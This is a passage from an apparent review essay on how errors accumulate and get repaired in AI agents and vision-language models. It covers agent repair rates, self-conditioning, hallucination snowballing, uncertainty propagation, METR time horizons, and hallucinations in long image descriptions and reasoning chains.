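A run whose context is sound at step 50 may still have contained errors earlier. The chance of no errors in 50 steps is 0.36 for any $r$. With $r = 0.1$, another 47% of runs contained a false statement but had removed it by step 50. On average, about 7 of the 50 steps take place in a false context, compared with 18 for $r = 0.005$ and 19 with no repair. For a written report, only the final state may matter, but if the robot pours coffee into the wrong vessel during one of those 7 steps, correcting the text afterwards doesn't help much.

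Miranda proposes testing a chain like this one against LeCun's formula on systems that include a verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, but gives no measurements. The best figures on repair come from *When to Intervene?* by Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), who collected 1,259 recorded runs of agents that browse websites and operate desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, three researchers checked every label, and the team recorded whether the agent resolved each error without outside help.

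The agents worked from screenshots on desktop tasks and repaired 54.8% of 1,202 errors. On web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 repaired 32.8% of 201 errors. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web.

These numbers don't fit a constant $r$. If every error had the same chance of repair at each step, a median of two steps would mean $r \approx 0.29$, and the agents would have fixed 97% of errors within ten steps. But 45% of the desktop errors were still there when the run ended. Some of them probably arose too late for the agent to fix, but agents also seem to notice some errors almost at once and others hardly ever. The two kinds differ from the start, since a predictor that Duan, Jia and colleagues trained on the few steps leading up to an error could tell with moderate success whether the agent would recover.

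If agents fix 55% of errors immediately and never fix the rest, the hypothetical 2% error rate produces permanent errors at a rate of 0.9% per step. The chance of having no permanent errors then declines exponentially, as in LeCun's argument, but more slowly. It is 0.64 after 50 steps and 0.16 after 200.

Task completion shows a similar pattern. Agents finished 60.0% of tasks when they repaired all their errors, 20.6% when they repaired none, and 18.0% when they repaired only some. Hard tasks could cause both the unrepaired errors and the failures, so the gap can't be attributed to repair alone. Newer models do seem to repair more of their errors. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64.4% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8%. The errors ranged from typing in the wrong field to switching endlessly between two pages, so these figures don't measure how often agents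 repair visual hallucinations in particular.

### When errors cause more errors

To test independence, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is difficult only because it is long. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. To separate new mistakes from inherited ones, they count a turn as correct if the model correctly updates its own previous total, even if that total was wrong.

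Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on, so the error rate $e$ was not constant.

Accuracy might fall over many turns because the context grows longer, as well as because it contains errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's history with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting value even with an error-free history, so length alone does some harm. It dropped further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters,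 including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost unaffected by length but still got worse when the history contained errors.

The exception was Qwen3 with its thinking mode on, which makes the model write a reasoning chain before each answer. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the reasoning chains never referred back to those answers. In this task a model can ignore them, since the dictionary and all the words are still in the context and it can redo the whole sum. A robot can do the same only if it still has a usable picture of the shelf. Zhou and colleagues also suggested that long reasoning may weaken a vision-language model's grounding.

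Reasoning probably doesn't remove the effect everywhere. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at reasoning problems in the context of 11 open and proprietary models. Performance across eight tasks fell by 10 to 20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. The effect persisted when the models received outside feedback, and even when they had correctly identified the earlier attempt as wrong. A complete wrong solution to the same problem is probably much harder to ignore than a single number from an earlier turn. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports larger losses from mistakes in the context, 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, for models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

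It is harder to say how common this is in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of those on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such a run are correct is subjective.

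Self-conditioning lowers $r$ in the two-state chain, because a step that corrects the mug's position may also introduce a false statement about the bowl. If that happens in half of all repairs, $r$ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the long-run chance of a sound context falls from 0.83 to 0.71. The chance of never erring stays the same, because the first error always happens in a context without errors.

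*Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues for a faster decline than LeCun does. In Majumdar's theory, departures from the right text make later errors more likely, and even departures too slight to count as errors can have this effect. The proposition as printed assumes that the basic error rate stays below some limit and concludes that failures must be frequent. This doesn't follow, because a model that never errs also meets that condition. The argument presumably needs the rate to stay above a limit. Majumdar also allows for verifiers that slow the decline, so his theory doesn't predict inevitable collapse for an agent that checks its work.

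### False claims that a model can recognise

Models sometimes make errors in the middle of an answer that they would not make if asked separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Each question was about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given university, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models began with "yes" or "no", before any working, more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6%.

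When the models answered incorrectly, they always justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about every false claim from its own explanations, each in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers use the term snowballing for the process in which an earlier false statement in the context makes later ones more likely.

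A habit of saying "no" can't be the main reason GPT-4 did well on these checks, where the right answer was "no". It had wrongly said "yes" to most of the questions about senators and flights.

Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced error rates to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Current models usually reason before they answer, so committing to an answer in the first word is less of a problem than it was in 2023. But a reasoning chain can still go wrong partway through. About 95% of GPT-4's wrong answers under the new prompt contained a claim that it could identify as false when shown that claim separately.

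*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models seldom openly rejected a false statement in their context when it was labelled as their own thought, but often did when the identical statement was labelled as a user message, tool output or memory entry. The study counted only open rejections. Agents frequently worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so changing the label mostly made them point out the error and did not improve their final answers. Silent correction is still a problem for the robot, because the false sentence about the left end remains in the context, where later steps can use it.

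Asking again also works only if the model has the right information. GPT-4 could tell that 13 doesn't divide 9677, but if the image encoder has already confused the bowl with a mug, asking again in a fresh session with the same picture probably won't help.

### Inherited uncertainty

Snowballing also undermines the uncertainty measures from the previous section, because they take the existing context as given. Suppose the robot's model assigns probability 0.7 to the object at the left end being a mug and 0.3 to it being a bowl. It samples "mug", so its next action is always to grip the handle, whereas if it had sampled "bowl", it would have gripped the rim. Once the word is in the context, the entropy of the action is zero, so a monitor that checks only this step detects no uncertainty.

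Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty at each step into an intrinsic and an inherited part. The derivation starts from mutual information, which measures how much the entropy of one thing falls once we know another. For the decision $y_t$ at step $t$, the earlier decisions $y_{<t}$ and the task $x$,

$$I(y_t; y_{<t} \mid x) = H(y_t \mid x) - H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

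Moving the last term to the other side gives the split:

$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}_{\text{intrinsic}} + \underbrace{I(y_t; y_{<t} \mid x)}_{\text{inherited}}$$

In the example, the total entropy of the action before the model chooses an object is $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$ nats. The intrinsic part is 0, so all of the entropy is inherited.

To compute the inherited part exactly, the software would have to follow every possible decision at every step. With ten options per step, a task of five steps has 100,000 paths. UProp samples ten paths and draws ten possible decisions at each step along them, which makes 500 draws for the same task. It then estimates what step $t$ inherits from the step before it by

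$$-\log \sum_{n} K\!\left(d\big(y_{t-1}^{(n)},\, y_{t-1}^{(k)}\big)\right)$$

Here $y_{t-1}^{(k)}$ is the decision the path follows, and the $y_{t-1}^{(n)}$ are the other decisions the model might have made. The distance between two decisions is $d$, and $K$ is a weight that shrinks as that distance grows. Widely scattered alternatives give a high value.

The later decision $y_t$ doesn't appear in this expression, so UProp measures how uncertain the model was at the earlier step without checking whether the later step depends on it. If the model also had to decide whether the kitchen wall is white or cream, that uncertainty would count too, although it doesn't affect the grip. The distance is also crude because it compares strings of letters. "The white mug is at the left end" and "The white mug is at the right end" are almost the same string, but the arm must move in opposite directions.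 Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues prove that their estimate converges if similar decisions lead to similar next steps, which isn't true of this pair.

They tested UProp with five language models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, and compared it with seven single-step measures averaged over all steps. On tasks in a Linux terminal, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, against 0.679 to 0.748 for the others. On StrategyQA, where models answer questions with the help of Wikipedia searches, it was 0.628, against 0.518 to 0.593. On average, UProp beat the best of the other measures by 2.3 points in the terminal and 3.5 on StrategyQA, but for one model in each test, ordinary entropy did slightly better.

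Leaving out the inherited part lowered AUROC on the terminal tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points. For four of the five models, this drop was larger than the one from leaving out the intrinsic part. After the first few steps, the inherited part also made up most of the estimated uncertainty, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the formula adds a term for every earlier step.

All these tests used only text. The derivation also assumes that the agent's earlier decisions fully determine each observation, which is reasonable for a terminal but not for a camera in a kitchen where the light changes and people move the dishes. The split itself applies equally to images and text, but nobody has yet shown that the method would catch the misplaced mug.

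### How long a task agents complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, which allows a rough check on LeCun's formula. It times skilled people on each task, runs each agent on the task six times, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, so it describes how difficult a task is rather than how long the agent works.

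In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months. They credit the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which correspond to a lower $e$ and a higher $r$ in the two-state chain.

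METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that by May 2026 its tasks were no longer hard enough to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a 16-hour task and succeeds half the time. If LeCun's assumptions held, $e$ would have to be about 0.000007, or one fatal error in every 144,000 tokens. Either these models almost never make mistakes or, as the recordings of desktop agents suggest, they fix many of them.

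GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, attempted each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures came from independent errors at a constant rate, each attempt at such a task would succeed about half the time, and all six runs would agree on only 3 to 7% of the tasks. In fact, they agreed on about two thirds. The formula fits these results only if $e$ is close to zero for some tasks and very high for others of the same length, in which case length explains little about which tasks fail.

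Time horizon estimates are uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

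METR published its newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

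One explanation is that developers can easily train models on tasks with automatic checks. Another is that these checks help during the task, since an agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, which raises $r$. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. METR's tasks are also mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the long horizons provide little evidence about errors in reading images. Code that rests on a false assumption often crashes, but a robot that mistakes a bowl for a mug may get no sign of the error until someone tries to use the bowl.

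## Long answers and long reasoning about one image

A model that describes or reasons about a single image usually gets no outside feedback on what it writes. The visual tokens stay the same as it writes, and only the model's own text is added. False statements tend to become more frequent as these answers get longer, and researchers disagree about why.

### Invented objects in long descriptions

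The simplest explanation is that errors accumulate with every word. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested this explanation on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, three open models from 2023 that are now far behind the best. They scored each false object by dividing its position in the description by the description's length, so if "kettle" is the 80th of 100 tokens, it scores 0.8. In descriptions of 500 MSCOCO photographs, false objects became much more common towards the end.

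Zheng and colleagues then changed the context to see whether the false objects would appear at a different point in the description. They used only 50 photographs, because people had to relabel the objects by hand. In one test, they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area. In the other, they kept the whole photograph, added two true sentences about it to the prompt, and asked the model to describe other details. In both tests, false objects appeared earlier in the description.

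Cropping adds no text, so the number of words in the context can't explain that shift. The two true sentences do make the prompt longer, but a follow-up test controlled for this by giving every prompt four sentences. Zero, one or two of them truthfully described the picture, and the rest were padding. The more true sentences the prompt contained, the earlier the false objects appeared.

Zheng and colleagues explain these results by two demands on a long description, which they call completeness and coherence. Completeness means that the model tends to produce a full description even after it runs out of objects it recognises, so it adds others that would fit the scene. If the robot's model usually names five things in a kitchen but recognises only the shelf, the mug and the bowl, it may add a kettle and a sink. Coherence means that the text must stay consistent with what the model has already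 written without repeating it. Attention must therefore stay near the regions already described and also move to new ones, and Zheng and colleagues think this conflict scatters it. They found that two false objects in the same description usually had more similar attention maps than two real ones.

The cropping result fits completeness well. The evidence for coherence is weaker, because a missing object has no matching region in the image for the model to attend to, whatever caused the model to name it. The position score also measures when false objects appear, not how many there are. And the study doesn't demonstrate snowballing, because it didn't test whether removing an early false object makes later ones disappear. It does suggest that the error rate per step, which LeCun's formula treats as constant, rises as the model has fewer true things left to describe.

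Another result counts against semantic entropy, which depends on disagreement between answers. When Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts to get descriptions of the same image, only about 30% of the false objects, on average, appeared in just one of the five answers, so the same false object tends to recur however the prompt is worded.

### HalTrapper

Zheng and colleagues turned their account into a method called HalTrapper, which provokes hallucinations to detect them. When the model finishes its description, the software replaces the end marker with "There is also", which forces the model to name one more object. Because the description was already complete, this object often isn't in the image. The software then flags objects in the original description whose attention maps are very similar to that of the added object as suspected hallucinations. It also prompts the model to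 describe what might lie outside the frame in eight directions, and adds to the suspects any objects that the model names there but doesn't report in the image.

The table gives the AUROC of each signal for telling false objects from real ones.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the description | 0.707 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| Token entropy | 0.677 | 0.655 | 0.707 |
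| Share of attention on the image | 0.449 | 0.643 | 0.573 |
| Attention map similar to the forced object's | 0.823 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
| Imagined outside the frame | 0.775 | 0.605 | 0.813 |

To suppress the suspects, the software runs the model a second time with a list $c$ of their names placed after the image. This raises the scores of the listed objects and of related words. The software then subtracts the second set of scores from the first:

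$$z'_w = (1+\alpha)\, z_w(v,x) - \alpha\, z_w(v,x,c)$$

Zheng and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$. If listing "kettle" raises the word's score from 3 to 5, its new score is $2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$. If "mug" scores 4 in both runs, its score stays at 4.

For LLaVA-1.5, HalTrapper reduced the share of descriptions with at least one false object from 52.2% to 41.6%. The descriptions stayed at about 100 words and mentioned almost as many of the objects in the image as before. The share fell less for a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 50.3% to 46.1% on a different set of images. Three competing methods that also subtract scores made that model worse.

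HalTrapper confirms that long descriptions can contain fewer false objects than these models usually produce. It is a less convincing test of the explanation, because a list of likely false objects would help regardless of why the model named them. Looking for objects "imagined outside the frame" may simply be a good way to find ones that often occur in such scenes. POPE's adversarial questions rely on the same associations without any long text.

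### Reasoning models and their base models

Reasoning models write a reasoning chain before the answer, so they produce even more text about the same picture. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training for complex reasoning might weaken grounding. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, tested a similar idea on small models. They compared eight reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the non-reasoning model that all eight were built on. On five benchmarks of visual perception, every reasoning model did worse than its base, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone lost less than models first trained to imitate written examples of reasoning.

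Later results are more mixed and show that training a model to reason doesn't always make it hallucinate more. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared six reasoning models with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. On MMHalu, which grades answers from 0 to 6, with higher scores for fewer hallucinations, the base model scored 3.50. Three models that Liu and colleagues had also tested scored between 3.00 and 3.30, but the other three scored between 3.57 and 4.06. All six beat the base model on POPE's random questions but did worse on MMVP, a test of visual details that models often miss.

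### How much reasoning is best

A chain may be long because the question is hard, so comparing naturally long chains with short ones would be misleading. Liu and colleagues controlled the length in three ways. They put a hard limit on the number of reasoning tokens. They also let the model reason up to a limit, stopped it, and added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Their third method changes the model's hidden states in the direction that separates long chains from short ones:

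$$\tilde S^{\ell} = S^{\ell} + \alpha\,\big(S^{\ell}_{\text{long}} - S^{\ell}_{\text{short}}\big)$$

Here $S^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $S^{\ell}_{\text{long}}$ and $S^{\ell}_{\text{short}}$ are averages over long and short chains. The strength $\alpha$ runs from −0.15 to 0.15, and higher values produce longer chains.

Liu and colleagues applied these methods to five reasoning models on six benchmarks. As reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell. Mathematical questions about pictures benefited from longer reasoning, while questions about what a picture shows did best with short or moderate reasoning. Strong steering could lower accuracy at the longest lengths by damaging the model in other ways, but Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern for all three methods, including adding "Wait", which doesn't change the model's internals.

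A chain that kept the format of reasoning but had no content lowered accuracy on both kinds of question compared with normal chains, so these models do better with moderate reasoning than with none. This is more likely because an empty chain puts a reasoning model in a situation unlike its training than because reasoning improves perception in general. The base models, which write no chain, still hallucinated less than the reasoning models.

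To compare models across lengths, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, RH-Bench, from 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. For each model they measure reasoning accuracy $R$ and perception accuracy $H$ at several lengths, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and sort the results by $R$. Their metric, RH-AUC, is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i} \frac{(R_{i+1} - R_{i})(H_{i+1} + H_{i})}{2}$$

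The area is 0.5 if perception falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as reasoning improves, and it approaches 1 if perception stays near its best until almost the end. The nine models compared scored between 0.46 and 0.63. The best, Ocean-R1-7B, also wrote the shortest answers to perception questions, averaging about 90 tokens.

Because of the rescaling, RH-AUC doesn't measure how good a model is. ThinkLite-VL-7B answered 63.3% of the perception questions and 50.4% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 59.2% and 48.9% for OpenVLThinker-7B. Yet OpenVLThinker has the higher RH-AUC, 0.54 against 0.52. The two accuracies are therefore a better first guide for choosing the robot's model. All the chains in this comparison were also short by current standards. The longest average on perception questions was 188 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about models that reason for thousands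 of tokens.

### Associative steps

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) attributes hallucinations in a reasoning chain to steps in which the model moves from what it sees to what it associates with the scene. The paper calls this divergent thinking. For the robot's model, "There is a white mug on the shelf" would be a normal step, and "Someone has probably just made coffee, so there should be a kettle nearby" would be a divergent one.

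In R1-Onevision-7B, the rates of hallucination in the reasoning chain and in the answer were almost perfectly correlated, at above 0.96. This doesn't show that the model copies errors from the chain into the answer, since a difficult image could cause errors in both. But copying is plausible, because when the model wrote its answer, the image received less than 4% of the attention given to the image and chain combined.

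Ma and colleagues then had GPT-5 label each segment of the chains as normal or divergent, and three graduate students checked the labels. Divergent segments had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones. Some of this difference may come from the labelling, because a segment that goes beyond the picture is more likely both to look divergent and to contain something false. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ordinary captions, where models add likely objects after describing the visible ones. This casts doubt on Ma and colleagues' argument that divergent thinking is a cause of hallucination unique to reasoning models.

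Their remedy provides a better test. For each word $w$ that the model might write next, they look up the probability $p_i(w)$ that each of the $m$ visual tokens gives to that word, and compute

$$E(w) = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(w)\,\ln p_i(w)$$

Ma and colleagues call this visual entropy. Ta and colleagues used the same name for a different measure, which is how definite the model's reading of the whole image is, whatever word comes next. Ma and colleagues state that their score lies between 0 and 1. This requires the $m$ probabilities to sum to one, so they presumably rescale them. After rescaling, a high score means that support for the word is spread thinly over the image. Without rescaling, a word that no part of the image suggests would score near zero and escape the penalty.

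Divergent segments had clearly higher scores than normal ones. When a word's score exceeds 0.5, the software therefore multiplies the probability of every candidate word $w$ by $e^{-\alpha E(w)}$, where $E(w)$ is the candidate's visual entropy and $\alpha = 0.75$. Suppose "kettle" has a probability of 0.5 and a visual entropy of 0.9, while "bowl" has a probability of 0.4 and a visual entropy of 0.3. Multiplying gives about 0.25 for "kettle" and 0.32 for "bowl", so "bowl" becomes the likelier word.

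The table shows results for another reasoning model, PixelReasoner-7B. It also includes PAI, a 2024 method that directly increases the attention weights on visual tokens.

| Change to the model's reasoning | Descriptions with a false object (%) | Accuracy on MathVista (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 62.6 |
| Penalty at divergent steps | 15.4 | 64.0 |
| Penalty at normal steps | 21.8 | 62.7 |
| Penalty at all steps | 16.1 | 61.4 |
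| PAI at divergent steps | 19.6 | 63.2 |

Applying the penalty at divergent steps removed almost a third of the hallucinating descriptions, while applying it at normal steps removed almost none. Part of that difference is built in, because the penalty is weaker for words with low visual entropy, and normal steps have low entropy. The software also identifies divergent steps by their entropy, not by GPT-5's labels. The experiment is good evidence that correction helps where visual entropy is high, but it is less certain that those steps go wrong because they are associative.

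### Uncertain transitions

Qian and colleagues studied individual words instead of whole steps in reasoning chains for 700 everyday photographs and 1,000 mathematical pictures. They found that hallucinations often follow transition words such as "However", "Therefore" and "Wait". The hallucination rate around these words was three times as high as in plain description. More than 70% of the transition words had a token entropy above 1.0, and more than 70% of the errors came right after these high-entropy words.

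High token entropy at "However" is a poor sign of visual uncertainty on its own, because "But", "Still" and many other words could also start a new thought, just as either "mug" or "cup" could name the object on the shelf. Qian and colleagues therefore also looked at attention. The share of attention on the image fell around uncertain transitions. The models also gave the image less attention when they wrote false words than when they wrote true ones. This difference was greatest in layers 11 to 20, where the models seem to connect visual information with the meaning of words.

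The models rarely recovered. After an uncertain transition, they paused to reconsider without a prompt in only 4 of 63 cases. When Qian and colleagues prompted them to reflect, the models corrected the error in 8 of 72 cases, or 11%. In one example the researchers traced word by word, the model wrote a phrase like "Let me check", but its attention to the image didn't rise. By comparison, the desktop agents that Duan, Jia and colleagues studied repaired more than half of their errors. The models and kinds of error differed, but the agents also received a new screenshot after every action, while a model reconsidering a photograph has only the same visual tokens and its own false text.

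To test the diagnosis, Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with V-STAR, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and, at uncertain transitions, attention to the image in layers 11 to 20. It also inserts prompts to reflect during training. On MMHalu, rewarding correct answers alone raised the score from 3.50 to 3.81. Training with the attention reward gave 3.92, with forced reflection 3.99, and with the full method 4.12. Rewarding correct answers would thus account for most of the gain from training with the attention reward. Its largest benefit over answer-only training was in geometry, where accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.3%, so it doesn't act only on hallucination.

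The two diagnoses may describe many of the same moments. A word like "However" often begins a step in which the model speculates beyond what the image shows, but neither team checked how often the other's warning sign was present. Qian and colleagues try to restore attention to the image, while Ma and colleagues penalise words with diffuse visual support. In PixelReasoner-7B, boosting attention at divergent steps reduced hallucination less than half as much as the penalty did, which suggests that low attention may not be the whole problem.

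### Does weak visual attention cause hallucination?

Many researchers attribute hallucination to low visual attention, the share of the model's attention weights that falls on visual tokens. Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning model gave less attention to the image than its base model did, especially in deeper layers, and that the share fell further when they lengthened the reasoning chain. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also reports lower visual attention in reasoning models. These comparisons show that weak attention and hallucination occur together, but a third factor could cause both.

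Part of the decline occurs because the attention weights at each step sum to one, so attention to added text leaves less for the image. If LLaVA-1.5 gave every token the same weight, its 576 visual tokens would receive 85% of the attention when the context held 100 text tokens, and 37% when it held 1,000. The image would contribute less to each new word even though the model still weighted visual and text tokens equally. The same dilution can occur over an agent's turns.

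The amount of visual attention is also a weak sign of hallucination. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it had an AUROC of 0.449 for LLaVA-1.5, slightly worse than guessing. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the same model, given a picture of a batter, wrongly answered that the cricket bat was under his body. Attention to the image was high while the wrong answer was forming, and it peaked at the layer where the model was most confident in that answer.

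Cao and colleagues think the pattern of attention matters more than the amount. They measure how sharply attention changes between neighbouring parts of the image in each layer. On questions the model got wrong, the layer with the smoothest attention favoured the right answer in 43% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the layer with the most visual attention. However, these are yes-or-no questions, so random guesses would be right about half the time.

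Other work also links hallucination to the pattern of attention, but to a different pattern. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) finds that attention spreads widely over the image for false words and concentrates on the object for correct ones. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) attributes one kind of error to diffuse attention in the early layers, and questions the assumption that hallucination comes mainly from too little use of the image. Cao and colleagues instead associate errors with sharp variation in attention. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Cao and colleagues compare layers within a single answer, while *Correcting Visual Blur* compares false words with correct ones. But they leave it unclear what a good attention map should look like.

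Several experiments change the attention weights to test whether attention affects hallucination, rather than only measuring the correlation. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) reports that raising the weights on the image lowers hallucination scores. This shows that attention can affect hallucination, but not that too little attention to the image is the main cause.

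In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates these claims. Earlier studies had found that more than 70% of a vision-language model's attention often goes to the system tokens (the start marker and the standing instructions before the image). Most of this attention seems useless. Chan and colleagues moved attention between the system tokens, the image and the user's question in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers, and measured how often the model answered yes. On three of their six benchmarks, the unmodified model answered yes more than 90% of the time, although yes was correct only about half the time.

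Moving attention from the system tokens to the question helped most. Moving it from the system tokens to the image helped less, and moving it from the question to the image helped least. If the model's only problem were too little attention to the image, moving attention there should have helped most, whatever the source. Deleting the system attention without reassigning it had little effect. The pattern held on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was MME, where many questions ask about the general identity of a landmark, a film or an artwork and don't require comparing details.

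Attention does influence hallucination, but attention to the words of the question can matter as much as attention to the image. Chan and colleagues studied yes-or-no answers, and their interventions affected other kinds of text much less. The most direct evidence for reasoning chains is Ma and colleagues' test of PAI, in which boosting attention to the image at divergent steps lowered the share of hallucinating descriptions from 22.0% to 19.6%. V-STAR also changes attention, but its training alters much else in the model, so its gains are harder to attribute to attention.

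Too much attention to the image can also cause errors. *V-ITI* (2025) gives an example in which a model correctly counted one object, then counted two after the researchers increased its visual attention. Zheng and colleagues found that PAI made LLaVA-1.5 repeat itself, describing "a blue and white boat" over and over in a picture of a harbour. A description that repeats true statements instead of describing new objects will contain fewer false ones, so part of PAI's success on captions may come from mentioning fewer objects.

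### False captions that raised accuracy

*HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a false statement in the context made the final answer better. A model wrote several captions for the same input, using the same prompt and settings. Three automatic checkers then voted on whether each caption was faithful or hallucinated. Finally, a model answered a yes-or-no question about the input, given both the image and one of the captions.

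The table shows how many percentage points accuracy gained or lost when the caption was hallucinated instead of faithful.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (GQA) | +2.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Robot grasps (Dex-Net) | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | +11.8 | +6.8 | +0.7 | +16.9 |
| Plant diseases (PlantVillage) | +14.7 | +17.2 | +8.3 | +9.8 |

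On five text-only tasks, the effect was small or inconsistent for most models, and sometimes strongly negative. OpenAI's o3 lost 13.8 points on a question about whether molecules can enter the brain. When He and colleagues divided the captions at random instead of using the checkers, the differences were at most 1.2 points and not statistically significant. The gains on images are therefore unlikely to be due to chance differences between the groups of captions.

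He et al. suggest that a hallucinated caption gives the model a useful hypothesis when the picture is ambiguous. In one case, the model wrongly called a skin lesion malignant after reading a faithful caption that described its irregular border. It answered correctly when a hallucinated caption mentioned blood vessels that pointed to a harmless growth. Accuracy rose when they mixed a moderate amount of hallucinated content into faithful captions, but fell when they mixed in a large amount.

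They also masked the hallucinated words that the model had relied on, using only questions it had answered correctly with the hallucinated caption and wrongly with the faithful one. Accuracy on these questions fell from nearly perfect to 70% for plant diseases and 38% for skin lesions. This suggests that the false words mattered. But accuracy would probably have fallen anyway, because He and colleagues chose questions the model had answered correctly with one exact prompt, and almost any change to that prompt would make it get some of them wrong.

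There are stronger reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The main results compare hallucinated captions with faithful ones, not with the image alone. A faithful caption that lists only superficial features may distract the model, so a hallucinated caption could look helpful by comparison even if it is no better than the image alone. The checkers also agreed with human labels on only 83.7% of a sample of 180 captions. He and colleagues count speculative content as hallucination, so a caption that guesses the right disease from faint signs could fall into the hallucinated group.

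The gains depend heavily on the settings. The table's GPT-4o results use captions the model wrote at a temperature of 0.6 with a 256-token limit. At a temperature of 0.3, hallucinated captions lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points on skin lesions and 4.5 on plant diseases. The effect also did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Hallucinated captions raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL by 9.4 points, but lowered that of the 7-billion version by 6.2 points and the 72-billion version by 4.9.

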